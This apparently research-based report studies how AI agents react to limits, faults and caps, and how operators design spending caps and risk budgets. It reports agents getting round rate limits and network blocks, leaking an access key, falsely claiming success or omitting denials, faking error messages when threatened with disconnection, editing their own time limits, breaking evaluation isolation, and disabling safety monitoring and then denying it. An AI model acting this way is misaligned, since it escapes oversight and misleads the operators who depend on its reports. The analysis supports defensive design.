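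In these runs the agent uploads the same report, so the action is no larger than before. It is riskier because the agent would normally have scanned the report first if the scanner had been working. A limit can cause this failure directly. Ma and colleagues give the example of several applications that share one allowance of requests to a scanning service. If an attacker uses up the allowance through one application, the scanner rejects the agent's requests while the upload tool keeps working. An operator could cause the same problem without an attacker by capping calls to the scanner but not uploads.

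In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues found 68 runs in which the agent received a genuine notice that the check had failed and still planned to continue without protection.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of obstacles, seven in all, including a missing web page (error code 404), a website that rejects requests because it has received too many (429), and a file the agent lacks permission to read. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an obstacle (65%), the agent did at least one thing that the researchers rated as medium or high risk, such as searching through unrelated files, weakening a security setting or contacting strangers. In 406 successful runs of the tasks without an obstacle, they found one medium-risk behaviour and no high-risk ones.

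The 429 error is the closest of the seven to a limit on an agent because it is a rate limit, though it is set by a website rather than the agent's operator. Four agent systems running OpenAI's GPT-5 model faced it in 72 runs. The researchers counted 44 instances of working around the restriction and 22 of contacting outsiders. These counts include plans and failed attempts. In another run, an agent that kept getting this error while fetching a dataset searched more and more widely until it found the site owner's résumé. It then used a simulated email tool to ask the owner for the file. Without the rate limit, it would presumably have just downloaded the file.

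Another agent had no permission to read a file. It ended up printing everything in its working environment, which revealed the secret in the file and the researchers' OpenAI access key. This was a larger action than the one it was denied, because an agent with permission would only have had to open the file.

The 65%, however, counts any run with at least one behaviour of medium risk, and many of these were snooping that did no lasting harm. A language model sorted the behaviours, and a second model agreed with it 82% of the time about whether a run contained one. In the permission tests, the researchers also left administrator rights available without a password, and some operators would regard an agent that used them as acting within its powers. These caveats affect how serious the 65% is, but they come nowhere near explaining the rise from almost nothing.

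Instructions to persist can make an agent resume work after it has sensibly stopped. In a small pilot with Claude Code, an agent was looking for a file that had never existed. It worked out that a network block covered the website it needed, stopped, and noted what it had found. But the researchers had switched on a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal, which restarted it. The agent then got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later sessions would read.

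How well the fault experiments predict agents' reactions to limits probably depends on whether the agent can recognise a limit. In Lian and colleagues' tests, a denial made every model less likely to switch tools than a fault did, with a gap of between 9 and 50 points depending on the model. The fault experiments therefore probably overstate how strongly agents would react to a clearly worded denial. They may be a fair guide to limits that reach the agent as bare error codes, as the restrictions did in Davidovich and colleagues' tests.

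### What agents report afterwards

An operator often learns about a blocked action from the agent's own account, which is unreliable. In Jha and colleagues' study, agents mentioned only about half of their risky behaviours in their final reports, and left out 41% of the ones they carried out successfully. In Lian and colleagues' test with the vendor folder, GPT-4o mini got around the denial in nine runs after the host's message had suggested another tool. Each time, it told the user that the job was done and didn't mention the denial.

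Some agents make up a technical fault. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) starts from an incident with a banking agent running on GPT-4o. A user threatened to disconnect the agent unless it handed over information. The agent replied with three realistic but fake software error messages, then went back to normal when the user changed the subject.

The researchers then built agents whose rules conflicted and removed their honest ways out one by one. For example, one agent had to help with a bill but could not open billing records. With every way out available, it invented no faults in 360 turns of conversation. It did leak information 62 times and drop its assigned character 26 times, both of which the researchers count as honest ways out. When they first blocked only the leaks, it began to cite "audit restrictions" that appeared nowhere in its instructions.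 When they removed more ways out, it invented faults in six of eight long sessions, between 1 and 30 times in each. In one case it blamed a slow handover to a billing module that was also absent from its instructions.

Rodríguez and colleagues call this behaviour spontaneous, which slightly overstates it. They added the instructions in stages, and before any faults appeared they had already given the agent permission to offer "plausible explanations" and hints towards this kind of excuse. They also tested only one, fairly old, model. More usefully, they found that the excuses began early. Even with the permission and hints, the agent invented nothing while every way out was open, but it cited made-up restrictions as soon as one closed, when it could still step out of its role.

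An agent that reports an invented fault can hide the effect of a limit, although the false report is not itself a larger action. If the agent reports a service timeout that didn't happen, the operator will look for a broken service and may never find out that the agent's rules conflicted.

### Tests of spending caps

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a case much like the 700-dollar refund. They work for Skilder, which makes the access-control system in the test, and they simulated the business and its tools. A user asks for an immediate refund of 1,200 dollars, which the agent should pass to a person. Six models handled the request ten times each. With a plain list of tools and no cap, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With a cap of 500 dollars per refund, it never exceeded the cap, but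 in nine trials it paid a partial refund of 500 dollars that nobody had asked for.

The agents with a cap took smaller actions. Their nine partial refunds total $4,500, compared with $64,800 for the uncapped agents if they paid the full amount all 54 times. In those nine cases, the agent also did only part of the task and treated that as a solution.

The cap probably had less effect than these totals suggest, because the agents under it also had instructions for their role, which the uncapped agents lacked. When Stettler and colleagues gave similar instructions to specialist agents with no cap, those agents did the right thing in 54 of 60 trials, or 57 in another version. The instructions seem to have kept most models from trying a large refund. Only one trial under the cap included a refund attempt above 500 dollars, so the experiment observed only one reaction to a refusal. The agent also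 had only the tools of a first-line support worker, so it may have had no larger action to take instead.

Refusals were more common in another test by the same team, and they worked well. Company policy allowed a refund only after the agent had opened a ticket and the customer had turned down an extension and then a credit. When the agent had a plain list of tools and nothing enforced this order, it paid too early in 9 of 30 trials. When the researchers added a check on the order, no early payment went through. The check stopped the agent in eight trials, but the agent could still complete the missing steps and pay a valid refund, and it did so in six of them. Fully successful trials rose from 20 of 30 to 27 of 30.

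Caps on computing costs also reduce spending. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) capped the tokens coding agents could use, and separately varied whether the software enforced the cap and whether the agent was told about it. Enforcement cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179 and lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent about an enforced cap had no more effect than adding a sentence with no content. However, a token cap is an unusually tight limit because everything the agent does uses tokens, so it can't switch to an uncapped alternative.

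*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tested agents that answered questions using information sources at different prices. On 72 questions that cheap sources could answer, it gave three models budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units, and all three spent more on average when the budget was larger. GPT-5.4 averaged 34, 62 and 90 units, and Gemini averaged 116, 191 and 248. Gemini bought the most expensive kind of research for 1.4% of questions on the two smaller budgets and 19.4% on the largest. A tighter budget therefore made this large, unnecessary purchase less likely, the opposite of what the larger-substitute argument predicts. Gemini and Claude Sonnet still exceeded the smallest budget on average, so these budgets did not work as hard caps.

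GPT-5.4 also spent too little when the task needed more, though the model's habits seem to matter more here than the size of the budget. On a different set of questions, which did require the expensive research, it bought the research in none of 115 cases when the budget was too small to pay for it, and in only three of 115 on the largest budget.

Shopping agents mostly keep to a spending cap stated in the request. Across the 22 agent set-ups in *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), 85% of answers complied when the user stated a maximum. When the user asked to spend "around" an amount, only 49% fell within the intended range, often because the agent spent too little. The agents in this test were choosing a basket of goods, so the results don't show how agents react to a refusal.

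When spending exceeds an enforced cap, the cause may be the way the cap is enforced rather than the agent. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, also compared different ways of enforcing a cap of about half a cent. One version estimated the cost of each call too crudely before allowing it, and spending reached 153% of the cap with one model provider and 168% with another. A version with a stricter estimate had no overruns. Anyone investigating an overspend should probably check how the cap estimates costs before blaming the agent.

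Few of these experiments compare agents that face an obstacle with agents that don't. The ones with the clearest comparisons are below.

| Experiment | Obstacle | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Seven ordinary errors | 1 risky behaviour in 406 successful runs | Risky behaviour in 1,297 of 2,000 runs |
| Ma and colleagues | Failure of a protective step | Protection dropped in 9 of 247 runs (random faults) | Protection dropped in 41 of 249 runs |
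| Davidovich and colleagues | Scope limits | Normal cost per task | Cost 16% to 167% higher |
| Stettler and colleagues | Cap of 500 dollars per refund | Refund issued in 54 of 60 trials | Nothing above 500 dollars, and 9 partial refunds |
| *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* | Enforced token cap | 13,720 tokens per solved task | 1,179 tokens per solved task |

The first two experiments found that agents took riskier actions after a fault, while the last two found that they took smaller ones under a cap. The experiments also differed in what else the agent could do, so they don't show that faults are more dangerous than caps. Jha and colleagues gave most of their agents wide access to a computer and the internet, while the tests of caps left agents few or no ways around the cap. No published experiment appears to have set an enforced spending cap, left a larger uncapped action open,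 and compared the results with uncapped runs. The evidence on spending caps therefore mainly covers cases where simple arithmetic already predicts that they work. For the refund agent, the missing experiment would cap refunds, leave the order-cancellation tool uncapped, and count cancellations with and without the cap.

### Recorded cases

In incidents outside planned experiments, the agents had plenty of room to act, but there is no matching run without the limit for comparison.

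*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-quoted case, in which a Sakana AI system ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When its experiments took longer than the researchers allowed, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. It could do this because the limit was in code it could change. The edit was a way around the limit rather than a larger action taken in place of the blocked one, because without a limit the experiment would just have run longer.

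An accident that Jha and colleagues had while setting up their study fits the larger-substitute pattern better, although the obstacle was again a fault rather than a limit. They asked an agent to open a text file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent looked for it elsewhere and ended up reading every text file in the researcher's public code collections instead of just one. One of these files contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI flagged and blocked the agent's account, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

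The largest case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

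Isolation is a scope limit, and these agents got past it on a far larger scale than in any laboratory study. This is strong evidence that a determined group of agents can get past a scope limit with a gap in it, but much weaker evidence that the limit made things worse. Agents with open access to one another and to the internet might have had less need to break in, or they might have attacked sooner. There is some reason to doubt that isolation was the cause, because the agents were apparently trying to learn about the scoring, which they would have wanted to know about even without isolation.

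OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Later that month it described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

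Weakening monitoring is riskier than almost any single action the monitoring might have caught, because it affects everything the agent does afterwards. The coverage of these cases describes agents misreading ordinary instructions and doesn't mention a limit blocking them first. If one had, these would be the clearest examples on record of agents replacing a blocked action with a larger one. But an agent that interprets its permissions too broadly could weaken monitoring without being blocked first.

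## Choosing what the limit counts and where to set it

Spending caps worked in the tests above partly because the agents had few ways around them. An agent with more tools has more ways around a limit, and how many of them would work depends largely on what the limit counts. A limit can apply to each action separately, to the total over a period, or to a result such as money leaving the company. The operator also has to choose a number, and a limit that counts the right thing can still fail if that number is badly chosen.

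### Single payments and running totals

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers and caps each payment at $500. The cap prevents a single large mistaken payment, and it is the easiest kind of limit to enforce because the host can check each request without keeping records. But the agent can split a $50,000 payment into 100 payments of $500.

A monthly budget of 5,000 dollars limits how much the agent can spend by splitting a purchase into smaller payments, because it can make only ten payments of 500 dollars a month. The company still needs the 500-dollar limit on each payment, since the budget alone would allow a single payment of 5,000 dollars. To enforce the budget, the host has to keep a running total across every account and request, and store it where the agent can't edit it.

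| Limit | Largest payment | Most the agent can pay in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars per payment | 500 | No maximum |
| 5,000 dollars a month | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 500 | 5,000 |
| Both, applied separately to three accounts | 500 | 15,000 |
| Both, but 20 requests arrive at once after the agent has spent 4,500 | 500 | 14,500 |

If a 5,000-dollar limit resets each calendar month, the agent can spend 5,000 dollars on January 31 and another 5,000 on February 1. Applying the limit to total spending over the previous 30 days prevents this.

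According to the documentation for Circle's agent wallets, an owner can set spending caps for a single blockchain (a network that records transfers) or a global cap for all supported ones, and the stricter cap applies where both are set. Separate caps of $5,000 on two networks, with no global cap, therefore allow $10,000 in total. The documentation doesn't make clear whether a global cap limits total spending across networks or spending on each one, so owners who use several should test this with a small cap. The caps count only USDC and its euro equivalent, so spending other tokens doesn't use up the budget.

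Simultaneous requests can together exceed the limit when the host checks the total first and updates it later. In the last row of the table, the host compares each of the 20 requests with the same 4,500 dollars, and all of them pass. The host can prevent this by setting the money aside before the payment goes out. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents that reserves computing resources, such as model calls, in this way. The software sets aside the most an action could use and later corrects that to the amount actually used. It releases the reservation if the action definitely never started, and counts the maximum as used if it can't measure the actual amount. It also counts each action against the budgets of the process that took it and every process above that one, so an agent can't get a bigger budget by starting helpers.

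Reservations block some legitimate requests. If the agent reserves 500 dollars for each of ten orders that turn out to cost 50 dollars each, an eleventh order fails until some of them settle, even though the ten cost only 500 dollars in total. Approvals, which let another party withdraw money later, cause a similar problem under Circle's rules. Circle counts an approval at its full amount when the agent submits it, so an agent that approves 5,000 dollars for a 50-dollar purchase uses up its monthly limit.

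Subtracting the estimated cost before each model call also ends runaway loops sooner. *Token Budgets* reproduced a failure in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, in which an agent made eight calls. With a check that subtracted the cost first, the same kind of agent stopped after two.

### Limits on an effect

An effect-level limit also covers money that leaves through a different tool. For payments, the simplest such limit is the small account balance that Fireblocks recommends, provided the agent has no access to any other account.

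An effect-level limit can also catch larger actions that an agent substitutes for restricted ones. If an agent resets a volume and erases 40,000 files, a limit on the delete tool counts none of them, but a limit on files lost would include them all if the host can enforce it.

Other effects are harder to measure than money. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* gives the example of an agent in a company chat channel. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The agent is allowed to open the salary files because the chief financial officer has access to them, so it opens them and posts the answer where everyone in the channel can read it. The software checks access when the agent retrieves the files but not when it posts the answer.

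Tool rules also miss programs that act directly, like the scripts that can get around Claude Code's file rules. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a grading program that contacts the university's course website directly. Isolating the program doesn't help, because the operating system has no way to check whether a grade is right. The slides recommend a separate check on outside effects, in which the program gets its proposed changes approved, checks again just before acting, and keeps a receipt that someone can compare with the real record.

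The second check matters because an approval may not match what happens later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the software did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

Effect-level limits take the most work to enforce, because the operator has to find every route to the effect, place a check at the last point before it happens, and recognise the effect in whatever form it takes. A salary figure, for example, is easy to spot in a copied spreadsheet but much harder to spot in a paraphrase. For an agent with general tools, it is probably best to reserve such limits for a few effects that would be harmful and hard to undo.

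### Actions that pass separately and fail together

Splitting is one case of a wider problem, in which each action follows its own rule but together they do something the user never allowed. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a running total fixes some of these failures, but that checks that examine one run at a time can't reliably catch others.

In one experiment, an agent running the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task for a user who had agreed to limited disclosure. Each action was permitted, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, the agent still disclosed too much in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every such failure and blocked none of the 120 control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never disclosed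 too much even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

The harder failures involve information that influences the agent without appearing in its output. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the only change is that the slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. The user is free at both times, so both offers are correct. But if the reason for the busy slot caused the difference, the assistant is leaking something about the interview.

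Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on any two runs, t and t′:

If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low is the request and other open inputs, hi is the private context, and obs is what the agent discloses. D picks out the part of the private context the agent may use, such as whether someone is free or busy, and α keeps only the details of the disclosure that matter to the policy. In words, two runs that match on everything the agent may use must also match on what it discloses.

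A monitor that sees only one run at a time can't enforce this rule, even if it uses a better model. Any run matches itself, so every run complies when considered alone. If the monitor never flags a compliant run, it can therefore never flag anything.

Nine language models that judged such runs one action at a time behaved much as the proof predicts. Eight approved the scheduling leak in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in three but also blocked one harmless trial. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When given both runs together, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

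An operator who worries about such leaks can compare runs, audit them afterwards, or accept false alarms. Hiding the reasons for busy slots from the agent may be simpler, but then the agent can't use them for anything helpful either.

The theorem matters less for spending limits than its generality suggests, because payments add up and a running total catches the excess. The leak may also be rare, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none in an 80-run audit. An agent's offers vary at random, so two different offers don't prove a leak. An auditor needs many runs, and even those give only statistical evidence.

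Some joint failures come from combining different actions, such as reading customer records and then emailing an outsider. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a method that records the types of action taken in each session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The paper proves that this prevents every prohibited outcome if each outcome requires at least one listed pair and the host checks actions one at a time. The first condition is harder to meet, because somebody has to think of every dangerous pair. The history covers only one session, so a pair split across two sessions would presumably be allowed.

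### A budget for accumulated risk

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to limit the risk an agent accumulates over a whole task. The software takes any explicit rules from the user's request, such as an approved recipient, a maximum of 200 dollars per transfer or a total of three emails. It adds a list of tools that similar tasks normally use. It also sets thresholds on three running counts: tool calls, calls that change data or contact third parties, and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of that count in past runs of similar tasks that were not under attack.

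The software blocks a call that breaks an explicit rule or uses a tool outside the list, and it tells the agent which rule applied. When a call would exceed one of the three counts, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so the budget is in effect a series of reminders rather than a cap. A threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then 67, and an agent that ignores four prompts can make 101 calls.

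The defence cut the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% on DTap, the hardest of four security benchmarks. When nobody was attacking it, the agent completed 80.4% of tasks with the defence and 80.7% without it. On the other three benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Some rival defences blocked more attacks on DTap or on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with them.

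Du and colleagues also switched the rules on one group at a time, which shows how much each kind of counting contributed.

| Rules in force | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Explicit rules on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus explicit totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus the three running counts | 1.4% | 6.4% |

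The ordinary limits accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Adding totals to the rules on single actions more than halved successful attacks in AgentDyn but had only a modest effect in DTap. The three counts had no effect on attacks in DTap. They reduced successful attacks in AgentDyn, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%.

RATION also reduced unsafe behaviour after two of the ordinary errors from Jha and colleagues' study. When a web page was missing (404), the unprotected agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, compared with 25.0% under the best rival defence and none under RATION. After a rate-limit error (429), RATION reduced the figure from 11.1% to zero. The agent still completed every task that had no error. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 12 and 18 runs, so the improvement on rate limits may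 amount to two runs. The comparison also turns the whole system on or off, so some of the improvement may come from the explicit rules.

Like a rate limit, the three counts don't measure the size of an action. Resetting the volume uses one call and deleting 120 files one at a time uses 120, so an agent under pressure to make fewer calls would have a reason to prefer the reset. Du and colleagues suggest that operators add measures suited to their own field. For this agent, the number of files affected would be an obvious choice.

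### What the truck logs left uncounted

The limit on US truck drivers' hours shows the risk of counting one thing accurately and ignoring another. Drivers may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour window, but they are usually paid by the mile, as FreightWaves explains. They used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to understate them. *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), a rule from the federal regulator, FMCSA, required nearly all drivers to switch to electronic logging devices (ELDs) from December 18, 2017. The government expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

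The rule did not change the limit on hours but made it much harder to evade. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, now had 11 hours and needed to average 60 to cover the same distance.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined what drivers did, using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule barely affected them. According to a summary from the University of Arkansas, the study used eight of these carriers as a control group. It compared the change at smaller carriers with the change at these eight over the same months, so that a busy year for freight, for example, would not look like an effect of the rule.

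Compliance with the hours rules clearly improved. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MH&L News, reports that 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators found intentional hours violations before the mandate, compared with 8.0% in its first months and 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018. In the published study, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely.

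Overdrive's *Study: Under ELDs, crash rates flat but unsafe driving violations are up* reports figures by fleet size from an earlier version of the study. They compare weekly averages before the rule with those under strict enforcement.

| Trucks in the fleet | Crashes a week before | Crashes a week after | Change in unsafe driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 160 | +35% |
| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +17.5% |
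| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | +12% |

These averages compare different seasons. When the researchers compared the same months of 2017 and 2018, crashes rose 11.6% for owner-operators and fell slightly for large carriers. Unsafe driving violations rose 43.4% for owner-operators, 18.6% for carriers with two to six trucks, and 6.5% for large carriers. So there is fairly good evidence that crashes didn't fall at small carriers, but weaker evidence that they rose. Scott and colleagues say only that they may have risen.

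Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding, telling the trucking magazine CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, and credited systems that report a truck's speed to its company. But the rule had already applied for more than three of the first eight months, and an industry-wide figure can fall while small carriers get worse. Fleet size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the study found more unsafe driving violations in fleets of every size. Bryan didn't dispute the finding on crashes.

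Other critics questioned the data. Overdrive objected that the study didn't control for miles driven. The researchers adjusted for national freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, which helps but doesn't show how far each truck went. An association of owner-operators that had opposed the rule noted in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* that states can take months to submit their records. But missing records would mostly come from the end of the period, so they would tend to hide an increase rather than create one.

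Before the rule, FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) found 11.7% fewer crashes among trucks that had the devices. Its data came mostly from larger carriers, which had chosen to install the devices and could use them to supervise their drivers. Owner-operators have no supervisor, so the device may have recorded their hours while nobody monitored their speed.

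The trade was bad if speed matters more than fatigue. Land Line cites estimates that tired drivers cause between 1.4% and just under 4% of truck crashes, and the University of Arkansas summary describes a much stronger link between unsafe driving and fatal crashes. A limit on speed would have covered what the logs didn't record, but US regulators have withdrawn a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles. FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) explains that driving slower than the surrounding traffic had become a hazard.

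If an operator caps an agent's running time or number of calls, the agent may stay within the cap by skipping a test or a backup. A record of time and calls would then show only an improvement. Before setting a limit, it is worth asking what the agent could do worse to stay within it, and recording that as well.

### Setting the number

The best way to choose the level of a limit is to look at the record of legitimate tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 past payments that a person has confirmed were proper, and 950 of them were for 500 dollars or less. A cap of 500 dollars would have blocked the other 50, or 5%. If those 50 were all above 3,000 dollars, a cap of 2,900 dollars would have blocked the same payments but allowed much larger mistakes, so the company should choose the lower cap.

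A cap that rarely blocks a single action can still block many tasks that need several. If each action has a 5% chance of exceeding the cap, and the chances are independent, a task with ten actions has a 40% chance of being blocked at least once (1 − 0.95^10). Setting several limits on the same task also raises the chance that a run exceeds one of them. RATION sets three thresholds, and 5% of ordinary runs exceed each one, so between 5% and 15% exceed at least one. That is tolerable when the agent only has to reconsider, but hard caps at the same levels would make many ordinary runs fail.

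An operator can't set a precise limit from a small record of past tasks. If future tasks resemble past ones, the chance that the next task exceeds the largest of n earlier tasks is about 1 in n + 1. With 19 past tasks, even a limit set at the highest value on record will block about 5% of honest tasks. To reduce this to 1%, the operator needs 99 past tasks.

A lower cap stops smaller mistakes, but it usually also blocks requests in the range where most honest ones fall. Suppose that lowering the customer service agent's refund cap from 500 to 200 dollars increases the number of honest requests blocked from 50 to 300 per thousand. If the agent responds to 1% of these blocks by cancelling a 2,400-dollar order, cancellations rise from 0.5 to 3 per thousand requests, at an extra cost of up to 6,000 dollars. The lower cap is then worthwhile only if the mistaken refunds it prevents, each between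 200 and 500 dollars, add up to more than that extra cost.

A looser cap interrupts fewer tasks but increases the damage a single mistake can do. A limit on the running total can make that risk easier to accept. If the company raises its cap on each payment from 500 to 1,000 dollars and keeps the monthly budget at 5,000, it can lose twice as much on one bad payment, but the most it can lose in a month is still 5,000 dollars.

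The level matters less when the limit is soft. Du and colleagues tested RATION with thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the highest value on record. The attack success rate stayed between 6.4% and 6.8% on the DTap telecom tasks and between 1.0% and 1.4% on AgentDyn. One would expect this if explicit rules stop most attacks and the thresholds only prompt the agent to think again. The level of a hard cap could still matter.

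Different kinds of risk may need limits set at different levels. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested ways of setting thresholds for the fields in a tool call, with a target of at most 1% violations. With a single threshold for all fields, violations rose as high as 21.2%, or the share of useful work fell as low as 0.4%. Separate thresholds kept violations at or below 0.3%, but the share of useful work was only 9.4% to 14.9%, compared with up to 43.0% for the loosest single threshold. An operator would probably accept that loss for the field that names the recipient of a payment, but not for the field that holds a note to them.

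A limit that is too tight can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) explains that a rule that is too broad refuses requests that should have passed, without producing a visible error. One common cause is a programmer applying a sentence such as "only managers may approve refunds" to the whole company when it was meant for one department. If the company runs last month's legitimate requests through the new rule before switching it on, it will find most of these refusals.

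## Making the cost keep rising past the limit

As the advertising example showed, an agent that has already incurred a flat penalty has no reason to stop early. The obvious remedy is a penalty that keeps rising with the size of the action. Evidence from reinforcement learning, finance and criminal law mostly supports this idea, but a rising penalty can still be very small for the largest actions.

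### Charging an agent for its impact

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer who rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room may not think to subtract points for breaking a vase on the way. An impact penalty is meant to cover such omissions. It is a term in the agent's objective that charges it for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

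r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_t is the state of the surroundings at step t, and a_t is the agent's action. The baseline s′ is a comparison state, such as the room as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β is the penalty for each unit of deviation.

A flat ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty instead, the designer can set β so that the penalty outweighs the seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

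### One vase or a hundred

A natural way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. R is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The unreachability penalty is then

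d_UR = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

This penalty is flat. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can never restore the original room, so R is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum of 1. If the agent breaks the other 99 vases as well, the penalty is still 1.

The Box gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, shows what an agent does under such a penalty. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays for good. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. But the agent then stands on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position, so both routes carry the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Raising β doesn't help, because it increases the penalty on the longer route too.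 On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour, agents with this penalty scored 0 with every baseline, the same as an agent with no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues repair this with relative reachability, which takes into account how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d_RR = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The formula averages the loss in reachability, compared with the baseline, over S, the set of all states. A box in the corner makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than a box on the right.

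Attainable utility, a related measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, uses a set of possible goals, G, in place of states:

d_AU = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′_t) − V_g(s_t)|

V_g(s) is the most reward the agent could still earn from state s if its goal were g. Agents with either measure took the longer route in the Box world and scored close to 1.

Relative reachability fixes the vase example less completely than the Box result suggests. Suppose each of 100 vases is either intact or broken, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which that vase is intact, which is half of all states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking k vases costs 1 − 1/2^k. For attainable utility, suppose the designer includes one goal for each vase, namely keeping it intact. (The figures ignore the agent's position and the time it takes to reach a state.)

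| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | Almost exactly 1 | 1 |

Under relative reachability, an agent that has broken ten vases adds only 0.001 to its penalty by breaking the other 90. If it gains anything from each broken vase, it has little reason to stop. The attainable utility penalty rises evenly with each broken vase, but only because the designer knew to list the vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help relative reachability in the same way.

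### What to compare the result with

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of moves whether or not it interferes. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change. With the starting state as the baseline, agents under relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Similarly, an office agent that is penalized for every difference between a shared folder's current contents and its contents this morning has a reason to undo its colleagues' edits.

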